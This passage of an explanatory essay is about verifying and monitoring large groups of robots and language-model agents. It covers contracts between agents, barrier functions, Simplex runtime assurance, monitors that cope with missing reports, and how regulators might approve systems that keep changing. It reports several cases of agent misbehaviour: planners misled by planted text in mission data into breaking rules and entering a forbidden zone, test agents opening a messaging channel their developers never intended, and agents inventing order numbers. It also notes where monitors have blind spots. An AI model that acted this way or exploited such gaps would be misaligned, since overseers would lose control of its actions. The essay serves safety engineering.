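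Verifying swarms of any size remains difficult when the agents are modelled with probabilities. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018), in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, developed a method for identifying properties that emerge in large swarms within a fixed time, and tried it on an algorithm that imitates ants covering an area. They observe in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that the problem is again undecidable for a broader set of properties, so their procedure cannot always give an answer.

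### Contracts between agents

Engineers can check each agent against a contract instead of checking the whole group at once. The contract combines an assumption about the other agents with a guarantee about the agent's own behavior. At the doorway, each robot assumes that the others enter only with a reservation and leave within 30 seconds, and it guarantees to do the same. The engineers then show that the doorway is safe if every robot keeps its guarantee. If 1,000 robots run identical software, the engineers need to check only one of them.

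*Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes two British projects that took a similar approach to large swarms of simple robots and small groups of autonomous sea vessels. The engineers first verified the design of each vehicle, then combined the vehicles' specifications, rather than their full designs, to verify the properties of the swarm.

Contracts can look circular, because each robot is safe only if the others are. The usual answer is to reason forwards in time. If each robot guarantees to keep its contract for one more step as long as all the robots have kept theirs so far, no robot can be the first to break its contract. This reasoning does not work for promises about what will eventually happen. If two robots each guarantee to go through a doorway once the other has gone, both can keep their contracts without ever moving.

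The main advantage is that the robots do not have to be identical. During an update that takes over a week, old and new versions can share the doorway safely as long as both satisfy the same contract. But people have to write contracts that are strong enough to keep the group safe and weak enough for every robot to satisfy. The proof also assumes that everyone who uses the doorway will leave within 30 seconds, and human loaders, who have not agreed to this, may block it with a trolley for longer.

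### Learned safety certificates

Doorways and grids have separate states that a program can count, but a flying drone's position and speed vary continuously. Control engineers often use a barrier function for such machines. This is a formula, *h*, that is positive when the machine is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The controller must always satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. For example, let *h* be a robot's distance from a person, minus two metres, and let α be one per second. At six metres from the person, *h* is four, so the robot may approach at up to four metres per second. At three metres it may approach at one metre per second, and at two metres it must stop approaching. A robot that starts outside the two-metre limit can therefore never cross it.

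Finding a suitable formula by hand is hard when many machines with limited brakes and motors fly close together. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers) to produce both the barrier function and the controller. Each agent uses only what it senses nearby, and a neighbour's influence fades to zero at the edge of the agent's sensing range, so neighbours can enter or leave that range without a sudden jump in *h*. The researchers proved that one valid function of this kind keeps a group of any size free of collisions if the group starts in a safe state.

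They trained the networks with eight agents and eight obstacles, which took about three hours on a desktop computer, and tested them in simulation with up to 1,024 agents. They report a safety rate (the share of agents that never collide during a run) of over 80% with more than 1,000 agents. At 80%, about 200 of the 1,024 agents would collide at least once.

In other tests, with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, over 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision. Crowding seems to matter more than the number of agents. In one simulated world, the 1,024 agents had 16 times as much floor space as the same number had in the crowded test.

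The theorem is consistent with the collisions because it applies only to a valid barrier function. Training pushes the network to satisfy the barrier condition at sampled points, but nobody has shown that the network satisfies it everywhere between them. Zhang and colleagues describe such a proof for their networks as difficult, if not impossible. The proof therefore covers any number of agents only if the barrier function is valid, and the evidence for the trained system's performance comes from measurement.

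The guarantee also assumes that all the agents use the same controller, and it does not ensure that they will reach their goals. As the simulations became more crowded, more agents failed to do so because they blocked each other.

Tests with real drones used at most eight. Six drones swapped places 32 times without a collision, but by the rule of three, this shows only that collisions occur in fewer than about 9% of such trials.

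The method still beat the alternatives. Controllers that calculated all the agents' movements together could not handle more than 32 agents on the researchers' computer, and the best competing learned controller had more collisions in dense groups. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) is one attempt by other researchers to close the gap between the theorem and the trained network.

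### Groups that contain neural networks

Proofs about neural agents are harder when the agents have memory, because the same sensor reading can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for checking properties over time for several such agents in an environment they can only partly observe. The method works only for a fixed number of agents and for piecewise linear networks.

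*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the growth in joint states by defining a cooperating group as safe if every agent meets its own requirement. Its method can then check the agents separately and in parallel. It measures the share of each agent's possible histories that would lead to undesired behaviour, and uses the worst agent's result for the whole group.

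This makes larger groups manageable, but it leaves out failures that arise only from interactions between agents. Thirty delivery robots that each pass a check for careful driving can still hem people in at a market square. The undesired share of possible histories is also not the probability of failure, since histories that rarely occur can make up a large share of the possibilities and common ones a small share.

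*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), which covers agents that learn by trial and error, identifies memory and multiple agents as the areas where current methods are weakest. The local histories of several agents can together cause a violation, and the number of joint states and actions still grows exponentially with the number of agents. For learned agents with memory, safety therefore cannot yet be proved for every group size unless someone can reduce the problem to one agent at a time.

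### What can be proved about language-model agents?

Agents built on language models break nearly every assumption behind these proofs.

The methods need agents with few states, but a memory of just 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold any of 10^5,000 different texts. They also need known rules for moving from one state to the next. A language model's rules lie in billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet turn these into a list of permitted moves. The rules also change if the agent learns or its owner replaces the model.

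The agents are also not interchangeable. Even copies of one model have different instructions and memories, so a checker cannot simply count them. Agents address each other by name, and the use of names made the general problem undecidable.

Writing the specification is another obstacle. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for LLM agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Most mistakes of this kind are hard to spot because the result is valid code. A checker can then correctly prove a property that differs from the one intended.

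The figures come from a single benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low. Newer models may translate much better, but a person would still have to judge whether the formula matches what people need.

There is a good case for proving properties of the software around the agents instead. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents share a budget of $5,000. If each agent reads the balance and then pays, two agents can both see $100 and each spend $80. This is the doorway problem again, and a model checker would find it with only two agents. A ledger can fix it by checking the balance and deducting the payment in one step, and refusing any payment larger than the balance.

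The balance starts at $5,000, and the ledger accepts no payment that would take it below zero, so it never falls below zero. This proof holds for any number of agents and any sequence of requests. It assumes nothing about the agents, which may be confused, hostile or running on a newly released model. The same reasoning supports Byzantine protocols and the filter that helped Anand and Pappas's agents agree on a number.

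Even with such a proof, the agents could stay within budget and buy 5,000 useless things. The proof also assumes that every payment passes through the ledger, and engineers can be wrong about such assumptions. OpenAI's test agents, for example, found a way to message each other that their developers had not intended.

Physical agents also need a link between the software and the world. A reservation system can guarantee that only one robot at a time holds permission to use the doorway. But if that robot breaks down, it may hold the permission forever and block everyone else. The company could make each reservation expire after a minute, but then a second robot might get permission while the first is still stuck inside. A sensor that confirms the doorway is empty would solve this, but engineers would have to test how often the sensor is wrong.

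## What can be checked while the agents are running?

A company can watch its robots as they work and overrule them when they are about to break a rule. This method, called runtime assurance, can make an unverified agent safe to use, as long as engineers have verified the much simpler system that takes over from it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out while turning an F-16 fighter over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up. The system worked without any model of the pilot, so the same approach can protect against mistakes by software that nobody fully understands.

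### How the Simplex design works

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has four parts:

- An untrusted controller does the normal work. In a delivery robot, this is the software that plans and drives.
- A monitor compares the robot's position, speed and next action with a safety limit.
- A fallback is a simple controller that engineers have verified, such as one that only brakes.
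- A switching rule determines when the fallback takes over and when it hands control back.

The switching rule has to act before the robot reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The fallback must therefore take over while the robot is still in a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as a state from which the fallback can keep the robot safe from then on.

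Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of two metres per second, its fallback slows it by one metre per second every second, and the monitor checks it ten times a second. At top speed, the robot needs 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop, and it can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore trigger the fallback when the robot is within 2.2 metres of a wall. If the fallback started at one metre, the robot would still hit the wall at about 1.4 metres per second.

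On ice, the brakes might be only a quarter as effective, and the robot would need eight metres to stop. The proof for dry pavements would no longer apply. The company could assume ice all year, but then the robots would have to creep near walls. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that a safe switching rule can be no better than the engineers' description of the recoverable states.

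### Why it suits agents that change

The guarantee depends on the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, so the untrusted controller can change freely. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), that controller may be complex and adaptive and need not provide any guarantees. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can change it without repeating the safety verification. The delivery company could install a new model on all 1,000 robots, and its argument that they won't hit walls would still hold.

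The adaptation has to stay inside the untrusted part. If a robot learns from its near misses and adjusts the same brakes that the fallback uses, 2.2 metres may no longer be enough. The guarantee also covers only what the monitor checks. A robot running a new model could deliver every parcel to the wrong house without going near a wall. Hobbs and colleagues say engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

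Some good fallbacks are hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made during operation can replace that verification. The paper proves its design safe and applies it to groups of F-16s under neural-network control. The design prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

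### When every robot obeys but the group breaks a rule

Suppose any delivery robot may enter a certain narrow street, and an ambulance may need the street cleared at two minutes' notice. Robots can leave only by a ramp, one every six seconds, so at most 20 can get out in time. If 21 are in the street, each may still be driving slowly, keeping clear of people and using a street it is allowed to use, so the monitors on the robots all report no problem. But the group has broken a mission rule, which is a rule about what all the robots do together.

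The limit of 20 follows from the same reasoning as the 2.2 metres, because beyond it the group cannot recover in time. It also depends on conditions, so if snow doubles the time each robot needs on the ramp, the limit falls to 10.

One solution is to turn the mission rule into local rules. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) does this with contracts like those described earlier. If the street has four entrances, the company could give each entrance five permits, which robots return when they leave. No entrance then needs information from the others, but a busy one will turn away a sixth robot even if the other three have unused permits.

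Permits cannot enforce every mission rule. Limiting which robots enter a street does not ensure, for example, that some robot visits it every day. The company therefore also needs a monitor for the whole group. To enforce the ambulance rule, this monitor needs data on which robots are in service, where they all were at the same moment, how old each report is and how fast the street can empty.

Delayed reports reduce the number of robots that the monitor can safely allow in the street. If reports can be ten seconds old and a robot can enter every two seconds, the street may hold five more robots than the monitor has counted. The monitor then has to close the street when its count reaches 15 to keep the actual number from exceeding 20. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) proves that a monitor's results can be more definite when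 engineers know the delay more precisely.

### What a monitor can conclude when reports are missing

Lost messages cause a harder problem. Suppose 20 robots have reported that they are in the street, and robot 700 has sent nothing. It may be in the street with a broken radio, or parked elsewhere with nothing to report. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so if it must answer yes or no by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them.

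*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable for a large class of rules that need evidence from at least two robots, if messages can go missing or take any length of time. A monitor that is never wrong and always answers on time must sometimes answer "unknown". If the robots report honestly, reports from 21 of them prove that the street is too full, but reports from only 20 don't prove that it isn't, because another robot's report may be missing or late.

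The monitor first has to detect missing reports. If each robot numbers its reports and number 7 arrives after number 5, number 6 is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal the loss of a robot's latest report, so each robot also regularly sends a short summary with the number of its last report. If a summary doesn't arrive, the monitor treats the robot as silent.

In an experiment with four simulated robots, these summaries used 24 of the 364 bytes each robot sent per interval. Without them, the monitor wrongly gave the all-clear in 25 of 72 checks. With them, it gave no false all-clears but returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks.

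Robots must also report when they join or leave the group, because otherwise a robot withdrawn for repair looks the same as one that has lost contact. When the researchers destroyed a relay station along with reports it had not yet passed on, the monitor gave false all-clears for a while because it had no indication that the reports had existed. Dating each answer solved this. The monitor could then report that the rule had held up to 10:02, for example, if that was the last time for which it had every robot's reports.

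In a large group, "unknown" could become the usual answer because at least one robot may often be out of contact, just as a job that needs all 1,000 agents to succeed often fails. To reduce this problem, the company can consider only robots that could have reached the street since their last report. If there are 30 of these and each is out of contact 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, all are in contact 97% of the time. The company can also count any nearby robot that is out of contact as being in the street, which is safe but leaves room for fewer other robots.

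### A test with language-model planners

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor of this kind on a simulated surveillance mission. Language models planned the work of three aircraft and one ground vehicle, while conventional software steered the vehicles and prevented collisions.

The system checks rules at three levels. A monitor on each robot checks that robot's rules, a coordinator checks rules for a squad of nearby robots, and a mission monitor combines the reports from all the squads. If a squad's reports are incomplete, the mission monitor will not give the all-clear.

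In the main test, misleading text in the mission data led the planners to break three rules. Together, the robots gathered a forbidden combination of information about a protected site and exceeded a shared limit on radio transmissions. One robot also entered a sensitive zone without authorisation. The researchers ran the mission normally, then with one report lost, and then with one robot silent.

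| Monitoring | No fault | One report lost | One robot silent | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot separately | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 9 |
| Central monitor that ignores gaps | 3 of 3 found | 2 of 3 found | 1 of 3 found | 3 |
| Mission monitor that tracks gaps | 3 of 3 found | 2 found, 1 unknown | 1 found, 2 unknown | 0 |

The mission monitor's score in the first column is perfect by definition, because the researchers used that run to establish the correct answers. In a more informative test of 500 varied missions, the monitor found every violation the researchers had planted. When they removed a random piece of evidence, it never gave a false all-clear, whereas the central monitor always did. The system also handled a rule much like the ambulance rule, in which each of three drones was allowed into an airspace but all three together were too many.

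The checks typically produced a verdict from a report in 3.7 milliseconds, or 42 milliseconds when the network lost a tenth of messages and had to resend them. Checking data for 1,000 robots took 1.2 milliseconds of computing time, but this was not a test of 1,000 robots.

Detecting that a robot had gone silent took far longer. With a five-second time limit, the system detected the silence in about four seconds but raised about one false alarm every two missions. With a ten-second limit there were no false alarms, but detection took about nine seconds, long enough for a delivery robot at top speed to travel 18 metres.

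The researchers describe the tests as controlled checks of the design, which do not show how often it would catch violations in the field. In the main tests, they assumed that robots report their own actions honestly. The monitor can detect only violations of rules that someone has written down. The experiments accompanying the proof about missing reports used the same four-robot system, so they are not independent confirmation. Most importantly, the monitor reports a violation but does not determine what the robots should do next.

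### Why stopping is not always safe

Braking is a good fallback for one robot near a wall, but if all 21 robots in the narrow street brake, they block the ambulance. Together, their precautions cause the harm the mission rule was meant to prevent, much as the stalled Waymo taxis blocked one another.

Stopping can be dangerous even for a single vehicle. Kröger and Brettin explain in *Automated vehicles* (2026) that regulations require a car that can no longer drive itself to make a "minimal risk manoeuvre", usually to a standstill. The result is only the least risky state available at the time, which may still be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle has to assess its surroundings before a manoeuvre can count as minimising risk. A car that stops in its lane just beyond a blind bend may be in more danger than one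 that drives slowly to the next lay-by.

Rules for restarting after a stop are also incomplete. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop and find little guidance on getting it moving again. One international standard requires human involvement in every restart. If the delivery company did the same and each robot needed 30 seconds of help, one supervisor would need more than ten minutes to restart 21 robots, compared with the ambulance's two minutes.

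The robots could instead all try to leave, but a breakdown on the ramp would trap the rest. They could also block each other without any breakdown. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses robots that must stay at least a fixed distance apart. Three of them can all obey this safety rule and still get stuck before reaching their goals, each exactly at the minimum distance from at least one other.

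There is no general method for choosing a group's fallback. If each can stop, go forward or reverse, the 21 robots have about ten billion combinations of moves, and the best one depends on where the ambulance is coming from. Leahy and colleagues consider the choice difficult even for one vehicle. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Researchers have proposed coordinated manoeuvres for several vehicles, and Mehmood and colleagues' design shows that a group can have a sound fallback against collisions. Clearing a street is harder because somebody has to decide which robots move first and where they go.

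It may be easier to arrange the work so that a simple fallback is enough. The company could mark parking bays along the street, leave room for an ambulance to pass, and let in only as many robots as there are bays. Each robot's fallback would then be to drive to its own bay and stop. This would also clear the way for the ambulance, unless a robot broke down before reaching its bay.

### What does enforcement cost?

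Blocking unsafe actions can also stop agents from finishing their work. Dantas and colleagues report that, in one study of language-model agents, a checker blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They warn that the finding rests on this one study and give it their lowest certainty rating.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, such as changing a booking, and ran each task three times. In the version with the strictest checks, a second copy of the same language model compared every action with the company's rules. If this checker rejected an action, the agent could revise it. The table compares agents with and without the checker.

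| Model and task | Completed safely | Completed in any way | Text processed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0% → 0% | 22.7% → 23.3% | 2.8 times as much |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0% → 0.6% | 21.2% → 21.5% | 2.6 times as much |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% → 4.7% | 28.7% → 25.3% | 2.2 times as much |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% → 2.9% | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.0 times as much |

The rate of safe completion was at least as low without the checks, so the checks did not cause it. They also had little effect on how many tasks the agents finished. Their clearest drawback was the extra computing, since the agents processed two to three times as much text.

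Sah and colleagues also found that agents rarely recovered after a block, but much of this seems to reflect how poorly they did in general. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the checker rejected an action but there was no other error. Both models were small, and stronger ones might recover more often.

Unlike a verified monitor, the checker was a language model and could misjudge an action. Many violations involved customer or order numbers that the agent had made up. The researchers suggest using ordinary code to confirm that each number came from an earlier lookup.

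Other studies suggest that checks can help agents finish their work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short programs to check each action against the current records, which improved safety and task success. The blocked actions would have corrupted the records and made the tasks impossible. Dantas and colleagues describe another system, Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

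As with the robots in the street, much depends on what happens after the monitor intervenes. A blocked agent may get stuck, but it can carry on if it receives a permitted alternative. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees from runtime checks on language-model agents cover only single actions or short sequences. An agent could therefore take 50 steps, each of them permitted, and still leave a customer with two bookings and no refund.

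## How can approval keep up with agents that change?

An approval normally covers one fixed version of a product, so an adaptive agent may soon differ from its approved version. Regulators and engineers have proposed four main approaches: forbid change after release, approve a range of changes in advance, widen an agent's permission as evidence accumulates, or have software keep the safety argument up to date. These approaches mostly deal with one product at a time, and all of them are harder to apply to a large group of agents.

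When one agent in a group changes, the others no longer work in the same conditions in which engineers tested them. Suppose the delivery company tests robot 12 among robots that wait five seconds at a blocked doorway. If the others later learn to wait only one second, robot 12 hasn't changed, but it was tested in surroundings that no longer exist. Sometimes every agent changes at once, as when OpenAI replaced its agents' model partway through the Navier–Stokes run.

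### Freezing the system before release

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes between "learned" and "learning" AI. A learned system gets its abilities in training and then stays the same in use. Its designer may collect data from flights and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. A learning system keeps changing in use, so nobody can examine every version, and the safety argument has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research problem and suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as a requirement for recurrent certification.

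The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's position that learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" for now. Models have to learn offline, and companies introduce each update through a documented change process.

EASA's 2026 texts cover more topics but don't obviously change this rule. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks how companies control which version is in use and how they detect a drop in performance. Draft guidance EASA released in June also covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and operations with no person present. Including reinforcement learning does not by itself allow learning in flight, because a program can do all its trial and error in a simulator before release.

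Even frozen systems may do only limited jobs at first. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in parts that need either of the two highest levels of safety assurance. An early FAA project involved a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it.

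A joint US and European standard is still unfinished. Its first edition will cover only systems that do not adapt in use, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft by SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee was formed in 2019, and one ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a study of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027. An agent that changes every month could go through more than 80 versions in the seven years since the committee was formed.

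Under this approach, the regulator decides, the designer supplies the evidence and every new version triggers a review. The review can reuse some of the earlier evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that in Europe, even a change to the computer that runs the model requires an impact analysis, which identifies the evidence that engineers have to renew. The main drawback is delay, since the FAA accepts that the need for assurance limits how often designers can update a system. If a review takes six weeks, robots that misjudge wet kerbs will keep doing so for six weeks after engineers have a fix.

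Freezing helps with groups, because 1,000 identical robots are much easier to reason about than 1,000 different ones. But a regulator who approves each robot has still not examined what they do together. For agents built on language models, a regulator who freezes the model would also have to freeze the instructions, the surrounding code and the agent's memory, or specify which of these may change. Changes to the instructions and code can greatly affect results, as in the spreadsheet tasks described earlier.

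### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to do this, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance for AI in medical devices.

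For example, the manufacturer of a program that reads chest X-rays might submit a plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could allow a release only if the retrained program misses no more cases of disease than the approved one on a fixed set of images. The regulator decides once whether to approve the plan, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update satisfies it. A change outside the plan normally needs a new review.

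This makes routine updates much faster, but the manufacturer has to do more work at the start and can plan only for changes it can foresee and test. The approach works well for retraining a kerb detector on photographs of new streets, but poorly for replacing an agent's entire model, because the new model may behave differently in situations the planned tests don't cover.

Small permitted losses can add up over many updates if each update is compared with the previous one. A plan can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the regulator approved.

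A plan written for one product can still fail in a group. Suppose the plan lets each delivery robot learn how long to wait, from one to ten seconds, before trying a blocked doorway again. Shorter waits usually save time, so all the robots may learn to wait one second. When ten of them meet at a doorway, they move forward together, block each other, back away and try again a second later, even though each is following its plan. To prevent the jam, the regulator would also need to set a limit for the group, such as requiring robots at the same doorway to use different waiting times.

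### Widening permission as evidence grows

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes licensing autonomous systems roughly as states license drivers. A licence would permit a system to carry out certain missions in certain conditions. An authority would grant it based on a claim about the system, evidence for the claim and an argument connecting the two. The evidence could include proofs, tests and the system's record in similar conditions.

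Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds throw it off course, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground. It could then allow either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and approve general use only after that. The drone does useful work from the first stage, and its flights produce evidence for the next.

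A companion volume by Tate and colleagues compares this with Maryland's rules for new drivers. For the first 151 days, new drivers may not carry passengers under 18, apart from close family, unless a qualified driver supervises them. The provisional period lasts 18 months and starts again after an accident or a driving offence. States developed these rules by watching many teenagers over a long time. Engineers would need to find suitable checkpoints for each type of autonomous system.

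For a system that learns, Tate and colleagues recommend new reviews at regular intervals, after particular events, or both. A monitor would compare the system's decisions with an independent standard of good behaviour, and a growing mismatch could trigger a recall. The review might widen or narrow the system's licence. If the licence was narrowed, engineers might be able to reset the system to its originally released state.

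Under this approach, engineers have to renew the licence after every change. They also have to decide which existing evidence still applies, which can be difficult. If the delivery company changes only the route planner, its brake tests still seem to apply, but they may not if the new planner sends robots down steeper streets. Tate and colleagues wanted a strong theory of how to combine old and new evidence, and concluded that the methods of 2016 could not support the release of systems that learn.

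The comparison with drivers is weakest when somebody replaces a robot's model. A driver with a good ten-year record is still the same person in the eleventh year, but a robot with a new model may have little in common with the one that earned the record. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which is behind the framework, also notes that some US military safety bodies already act much like certifiers, but that their work is poorly connected to development and testing.

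A licence could apply to a group, although the framework mostly considers single systems and small teams of people and machines. The city might license the delivery company for 50 robots, then 200, then 1,000. Because a group's behaviour can change abruptly as it grows, a good record with 200 robots would better justify a cautious trial of 300 than an immediate move to 1,000. According to the companion volume, formal verification, one of the main sources of evidence, becomes even harder with hundreds or thousands of agents.

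### Safety arguments that update themselves

An assurance case usually describes the system as it was when the case was written. Leahy and colleagues discuss dynamic assurance cases, in which the requirements and the evidence for them can change after release. They want an autonomous system to work out for itself whether a change has weakened its original verification and warn its users if so.

At the delivery company, the claim that a robot stops before hitting a wall might depend on brake tests, whose results depend on the state of its tyres. Suppose the tests showed that the robot stops within two metres, but its sensors now record stops of two and a half. The software would mark every claim that relied on the two-metre figure as unsupported and alert the supervisors. The robot might then have to drive more slowly until an engineer had inspected it.

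Leahy and colleagues also want systems to distinguish two problems that can look alike. A robot may be outside the conditions it was built for, or its description of those conditions may be wrong. If engineers approved it for temperatures above freezing and it slides at minus five, it should not have been out. If it slides at plus three because wet leaves cover the pavement, temperature was a poor guide to where it could drive safely, and every robot's limits need correcting.

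The most ambitious version would let a system renew its own verification, for example by running more simulations after it learns something. People would decide the rules in advance, and software would apply them to each change. This would take a lot of effort to build but could make each review take very little. Somebody would still have to verify the software that does the checking.

Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787 that shows how this can go wrong. Developers built a test into the aircraft's software to check whether packets of transponder data were correctly aligned, so that the software could recover from misaligned packets. This made the test part of the system, and nothing outside the system checked it. The developers set no standard for how well the recovery should work and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned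 or how long each recovery took.

One solution is to keep the verifier simple and fixed, and to approve it separately, as engineers do with fallback controllers. The verifier should not rely on the model it is checking, because the two would share blind spots. But a fixed verifier can test only for the dangers its designers thought of.

In a group, each robot's safety argument relies on assumptions about other robots. If 33 robots change in a day and each change affects an assumption in ten other robots' arguments, the software has 330 more arguments to recheck. Contracts like those described earlier would reduce this number. If every robot guarantees to leave a doorway within 30 seconds, a change to one robot affects the others' doorway arguments only if it breaks that guarantee. This works only for interactions that engineers have anticipated and written into a contract.

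### A thousand changes a month

Suppose each of the delivery company's 1,000 robots learns by itself and changes once a month, and one person needs a day to review a change. The company then has about 33 changes to review every day, so it needs about 33 reviewers on duty daily. During the day a reviewer spends on robot 12, about 33 other robots change. Within a week, about 233 have changed, and the review of robot 12 no longer describes the current group.

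The company could reduce the load by reviewing fewer changes or by having fewer versions.

| Arrangement | Reviews per month | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Review every robot's change | 1,000 | The group changes during the reviews |
| Review one change in ten | 100 | Rare faults get through |
| One version for each of ten districts | 10 | Versions clash where districts meet |
| One version for all the robots | 1 | A missed fault reaches every robot |

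Sampling works well for common faults. If 50 of the month's 1,000 changes are harmful and a review always recognises a harmful change, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only one change is harmful, the sample will miss it 90% of the time. The company can improve these odds by always reviewing the changes that could do the most damage, such as those to braking, and sampling the rest.

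A shared version saves far more work. Robots would send their experience to the depot, where engineers would use it to train one new version a month. The company could spend 20 days of a reviewer's time on that version and still do only 2% of the original review work. The robots would lose some local knowledge, though, and a flaw the reviewer missed could make many of them fail at the same time. Robots that also keep their own memories will not be identical, even with the same software. The company could limit these differences by allowing only certain kinds of memory, such as a list of locked gates.

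Staged release limits the damage from a missed fault. The company might give the new version to ten robots for a day and then to 100 for a week, for a total of 7,100 robot-hours. If there are no failures in that time, the rule of three suggests that failures occur less than about once in 2,400 hours. This trial would reveal a fault that regularly strands robots, but it is far too short to show that accidents happen less than once in a million hours.

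Faults in interactions are easier to miss. When 100 of the 1,000 robots have the new version and all 1,000 mix freely, only about 1% of meetings are between two new robots. A fault that occurs only in such meetings will become about 100 times as common after the full release. The company can get better evidence by giving all 100 early copies to robots in one district, where they will mostly meet each other. The test may still miss problems that depend on other districts or a larger group.

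The company also needs a way to undo an update. Restoring the old software is quick, but it does not correct the false reports that faulty robots have already sent to others. Engineers would have to find and delete those reports, or the restored software would act on them.

For this company, a shared monthly version with staged release seems much better than 1,000 separate reviews. It gives reviewers time to work properly and keeps most of the benefit of learning. The case is weaker where agents do very different jobs, because one agent's experience may be of little use to another.

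### Who is responsible for a system that keeps changing?

Critics can object that continuous approval weakens accountability. When a product stays the same after approval, an investigator can establish which version was in use, what evidence supported it and who signed the approval. If a robot changes every month and software applies the approval rules, no person may have reviewed the version that hit someone. The company can blame the regulator's plan, and the regulator can blame the company's tests. Each update may also have seemed too small to matter.

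In aviation, the FAA holds a system's designer and maintainer accountable unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. It also discourages people from describing AI as if it were human, because this can obscure who is responsible. In its 2024 guidance, EASA expects accountability to stay the same where people fully oversee a system, but says it will need to be reconsidered as machines are given more authority.

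A frozen system can become unsafe because its surroundings keep changing. The FAA notes that a fixed model may perform worse once conditions move outside the range its developer considered. A delivery robot approved before electric scooters became common might misjudge how fast they approach, and would keep making that mistake until it was updated. In a city with several delivery companies, the other companies' robots may also change without notice. Whoever refuses an update is therefore also responsible for the consequences.

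Accountability therefore depends more on good records and clear duties than on keeping the software the same. EASA's proposal, as Halldale reports it, would require traceable records that support investigations. The delivery company could store every version with its test results and the times each robot used it, and a named manager could sign the rules the software uses to accept changes. Because the robots share versions, an investigator would have 12 versions to examine after a year instead of 12,000.

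## Can the results be checked instead of the agents?

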